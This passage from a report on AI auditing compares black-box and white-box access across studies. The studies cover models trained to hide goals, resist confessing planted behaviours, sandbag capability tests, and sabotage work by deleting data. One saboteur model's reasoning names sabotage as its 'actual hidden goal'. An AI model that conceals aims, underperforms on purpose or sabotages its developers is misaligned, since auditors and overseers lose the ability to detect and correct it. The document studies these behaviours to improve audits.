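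Internals might also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. Comparing its answers to conservative and liberal users covers only the questions the auditor asks. Casper and colleagues suggest training a classifier on the model's activations to distinguish the two kinds of user. If the classifier can't, the model probably has no information to base different answers on. That would be strong evidence, but a capable model's activations will nearly always reflect what the user writes. The classifier will then succeed, and the auditor will have to compare answers after all.

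Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. These materials can help an auditor decide what to test for. For instance, if the people who rated a model's answers during training came from one narrow group, the auditor can test for that group's biases.

### The case for outputs

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access "minimally necessary" for an informative audit. Auditors can use it on any kind of AI system and easily repeat the queries, and it carries less risk than stronger access. The results are also "faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice", whereas a finding about activations still has to be connected to behaviour. The paper leaves open when auditors need more than outputs, so it is closer to Casper and colleagues' position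 than the two titles suggest.

In 2021, while lobbying the EU over its planned AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim was also about source code, whereas a language model's behavior depends mostly on its weights.

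The argument from faithfulness is a good one for the prompts an auditor tries, as long as the system treats auditors and customers alike. But an audit through Anthropic's API would have missed the decline of Claude Code in spring 2026. A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test.

### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Anthropic researchers and others trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training in ways the developers didn't intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective.

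Four teams are too few to separate the value of their tools from the skill of their members, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the test. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent that could start fresh each time. The agent could talk to the model, search the model's training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts, and it often failed because it settled too early on a wrong idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent.

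Anthropic reports that the interpretability tools and the search of training data were "key to winning". This supports Casper and colleagues, but only part of that support comes from the auditor's access to the model's internals, because training data are a separate kind of access. Anthropic had also developed its agent on this game, so the agent might do worse on another model.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

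AuditBench compares tools on many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right, which is a generous standard.

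The agent could always chat with the model and set its system prompt. Three of the additional black-box tools let it write the beginning of the model's answer, ask the model to write the user's next message, or remove the formatting that marks a conversation and let the model continue raw text. In some runs, a helper model generated many varied inputs for these tools.

| Added to ordinary chat | Type of tool | Success rate |
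|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 35.5% |
| Raw text, with helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User's next message, with helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Beginning of the answer, with helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three without helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Honesty steering modifies a model's activations by adding a pattern associated with honest answers. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false reports.

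Other white-box tools did better on some models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents describing the behaviour, then trained them not to confess to it, using either a milder or a stronger method. With the milder method, the agent's success rate was 40.2 percent with chat alone and averaged 46.9 percent across the five white-box tools. With the stronger method, the white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessions. On these, no tool of any kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

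One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. Using chat alone, the investigating agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label, it succeeded in 8, because features related to AI governance led it to ask about policy. But it succeeded in 15 with two of the black-box tools that use a helper. Another model had learned to cheat on programming tests. The autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked only general questions about code and missed the cheating. A better agent might have learned more from the same evidence, so these results depend on the agent as well as the tools.

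They also don't show that an ordinary API is enough. Chat APIs usually add the conversation formatting themselves, so customers can't remove it, and many don't let customers write the start of the model's answer. Achieving success rates above 50 percent therefore required more control than most customers have. For a customer who can only chat, 35.5 percent is the closer comparison.

### When a model explains itself

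A white-box tool can seem useful only because no one asked the model the right question. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by controlling how well each model explained itself. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. For example, a model might receive ten facts about a car and recommend buying it only if it was red and had more than 200 horsepower. A third of the models learned to give their real rule as the reason, a third learned to give a false one, and the rest learned no explanation.

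GPT-5.1 then saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and tried to work out the rule behind them. Another model applied the inferred rule to 90 new cases. The table shows the percentage of decisions it predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about two points.

| Evidence besides the ten decisions | True explanation | No explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
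| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |
| None, but the form of the rule is known | 76.3 | 77.1 | 78.5 |

Asking the models worked at least as well as any white-box tool when they explained themselves truthfully. When they didn't, only gradient-based methods helped. Relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact contributed to the answer, worked best. More than half the variation in its scores depended on whether a fact was part of the rule. The figure was at most 2.3 percent for the autoencoders and for the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to vectors from earlier layers. Those tools mostly detected which facts the prompt contained rather than how the model used them.

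The last row suggests that internal access may not account for the whole gain. It shows the result for a simple program that was told in advance that the rule was a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests. The program searched for trees that fitted the ten decisions and did almost as well as relevance patching, without looking inside the model. In a real audit, though, no one knows in advance what form the rule takes.

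Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can help an ideal auditor. Let D be the decisions the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation and W the tool's output. If Acc is the best achievable accuracy, then

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(I/2)

where I is the information that W adds about the model's next decision, beyond what D, V and the new case already provide. If the explanation is complete and true, I is zero and no tool can help. The gain is never negative because an ideal auditor can ignore a useless tool. The agent in AuditBench could not, and several tools made it worse.

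Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found a similar dependence on explanations in a more realistic setting. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with a bias, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, and had an AI agent audit 163 of them. With outputs alone, the agent did better the more often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (correlation 0.79). All three white-box tools helped it find the racial bias, but on an age bias, honesty steering lowered its average score by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5.

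Wang and colleagues also give a reason to doubt some of the negative results in Pando. Pando's training had damaged the models' general abilities and made their reasoning look unnatural. When they retrained 80 of the models by a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on those that regained most of their general ability. White-box tools may therefore work better on real models than on these artificial ones. But among the models with a gender bias, a white-box tool recovered less about the bias from those with better chat quality.

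### Hidden abilities and open sabotage

A model might also deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team had to identify which ones. Using outputs and probes (simple classifiers that read activations), the auditors judged only one of the five correctly. When they could also train the models, they got two right, still worse than guessing.

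The probes detected signs of deception in a sandbagging model, but they also flagged harmless ones. The UK's AI Security Institute, which took part, still called white-box methods "significantly more promising" than black-box ones. Fine-tuning was the most useful kind of access. Training on a single correct answer brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so it was better for measuring a model's ability than for proving that the model had hidden it.

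Auditing from outputs worked much better when a model made no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated tool held about 2,100 test conversations with the models. A researcher who read selected conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours.

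Without the researcher, the automated audit flagged only one of the three sabotaging models, because averaging across conversations hid the clear evidence in a few of them. The conversations also included reasoning that customers don't normally see. In one, a model wrote that its "actual hidden goal" was to sabotage Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the models to conceal their sabotage, so the result is weak evidence about models that do conceal it.

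### Can an open model stand in for a closed one?

In "Surrogate Fidelity", Chlenski and colleagues tested whether findings about open-weight models carry over to closed ones, using measurements that also work through an API that returns logprobs.

Suppose the answer to a question is "yes" or "no". The difference between the two tokens' logprobs equals the difference between their logits, so

log p(yes) − log p(no) = h · (w_yes − w_no)

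Here h is the model's last internal vector, w_yes and w_no are the two tokens' rows in the output matrix, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The difference therefore measures how far h extends in the direction that separates "yes" from "no". It equals the projection of h onto that direction, multiplied by the distance between w_yes and w_no.

In the toy model from earlier, let token A mean "yes" and token B mean "no". Their rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the direction is (1, −1). If h is (2, 1), the logit difference is 2 − 1 = 1, which favours "yes" by about 2.7 to 1. Suppose the auditor deletes a sentence from the prompt and h becomes (1, 3). The difference falls to 1 − 3 = −2, which favours "no" by about 7.4 to 1. The sentence had therefore raised the difference by 1 − (−2) = 3.

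This is a causal measurement, because the auditor changed only the sentence. Testing each sentence in a ten-sentence prompt takes eleven requests, or many more if the API returns only text. But the method measures only one direction of the internal vector. If deleting the sentence had moved h to (3, 2), the difference would still have been 1, and the auditor would have seen no effect. Deleting a sentence can also make the passage incoherent, which may change the answer for reasons unrelated to what the sentence said.

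Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. They measured agreement with r², the share of the variation in one model's results that another model's results explain.

| What they compared between two models | Models | Median r² |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for "yes" over "no" | All 11 | 0.72 |
| Effect of deleting each sentence | All 11 | 0.45 |
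| Average attention to each sentence | 5 open | 0.90 |
| Size of the change in the last internal vector | 5 open | 0.84 |
| How well that change lined up with the yes–no direction | 5 open | 0.20 |
| One model's attention and the other's sentence effects | Open with all 11 | 0.002 |

An open model that gives the same answers as a closed one may rely on different sentences. Random variation explains little of this difference, because repeated measurements agreed with an r² of at least 0.91. Results for single words were worse, with a median of 0.17.

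The contrast between 0.72 and 0.45 is smaller than it looks, though, because much of the agreement on answers is agreement on whether the answer is yes or no. Among questions whose correct answer was yes, the medians were 0.50 for answers and 0.43 for sentence effects. Among those whose correct answer was no, they were 0.41 and 0.43. So once the correct answer was held fixed, the models agreed only moderately on both answers and sentence effects.

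A stand-in model was more reliable when one sentence strongly supported the answer. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B to guess which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. In the third of questions where Qwen relied most heavily on a single sentence, it was right 82 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for choosing the sentence with the most words in common and 29 percent for chance. On the other questions, it was right 47 percent of the time. An auditor with API access to logprobs can check a stand-in this way before relying on it.

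Attention patterns explained almost none of the variation in which sentences changed another model's answer, even though they come from inside the model and are very consistent. Consistent attention patterns are therefore not proof that two models work alike, and internal measurements need testing against the model's behaviour like any other evidence. The study doesn't show that all internal measurements are this weak, and in Pando the gradients did identify the facts that mattered. The attention study also tested attention against the effects of deleting text, which suits black-box methods.

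### Which questions need which access?

Auditors usually have several questions, which require different kinds of access. The table lists the minimum access needed to answer each one, based on the experiments above and in earlier sections.

| Question | Least access that answers it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the version that the auditors evaluated? | Text and reference answers for a complete swap; attestation by the provider's hardware for an exact match | Text often misses small changes |
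| How large is it? | Text for a rough size; logprobs and logit bias for the width | The exact parameter count, which needs the provider's documents |
| Has it changed? | Logprobs, collected regularly | What changed and why, which needs the provider's records |
| Which parts of the prompt led to this answer? | Logprobs, or many samples of text | How the model used them |
| How did the model reach this answer? | Activations and the ability to alter them | No method yet gives a complete account |
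| Can it do more than its test scores suggest? | Fine-tuning | Whether it was hiding the ability or has just learned it |
| Does it have a hidden aim? | Text, if the model gives itself away | No known kind of access can rule one out |

### Access between an API and the weights

Casper and colleagues describe several ways to let auditors study a model's internals without giving them the weights. With what they call "de facto white-box" access, auditors send the provider instructions to read activations, calculate gradients or fine-tune the model, and receive only the results. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock version of the model before the provider runs them on the real one.

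The results can leak weights, as the output matrix leaks through logits. Casper and colleagues warn that an auditor might reconstruct parameters from some products of weights and activations, and suggest a procedure for settling disputes over requests for them. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, with full access. Nuclear inspectors already work on site, and financial auditors have confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules that AI auditors could adopt.

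AuditBench's three best tools needed no activations, only control over the raw text that the model received. This suggests that a provider could take an easier step than granting direct access, by giving approved auditors that control along with logprobs and unedited reasoning. Limiting this to auditors would be wise, since the same control could help people get around a model's safety training.

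An on-site inspection covers only the weights the auditor saw. Customers would still need a way to know that the API runs the same weights. Hardware that proves which weights are loaded, like the system Cai and colleagues tried on an Nvidia chip, could provide one. It would prove the model's identity but not its safety, so it would add to an audit rather than replace one.

Rules on access are still vague. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three more definite levels. Black-box access and minimal information might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. A large jump in ability would call for grey-box access, which reveals some internals. The highest level adds full white-box access and comprehensive information.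 *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also proposes graded levels of assurance, with "deep, secure, and timely access" for auditors. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model for its own evaluations, through an API or other technical means, including source code.
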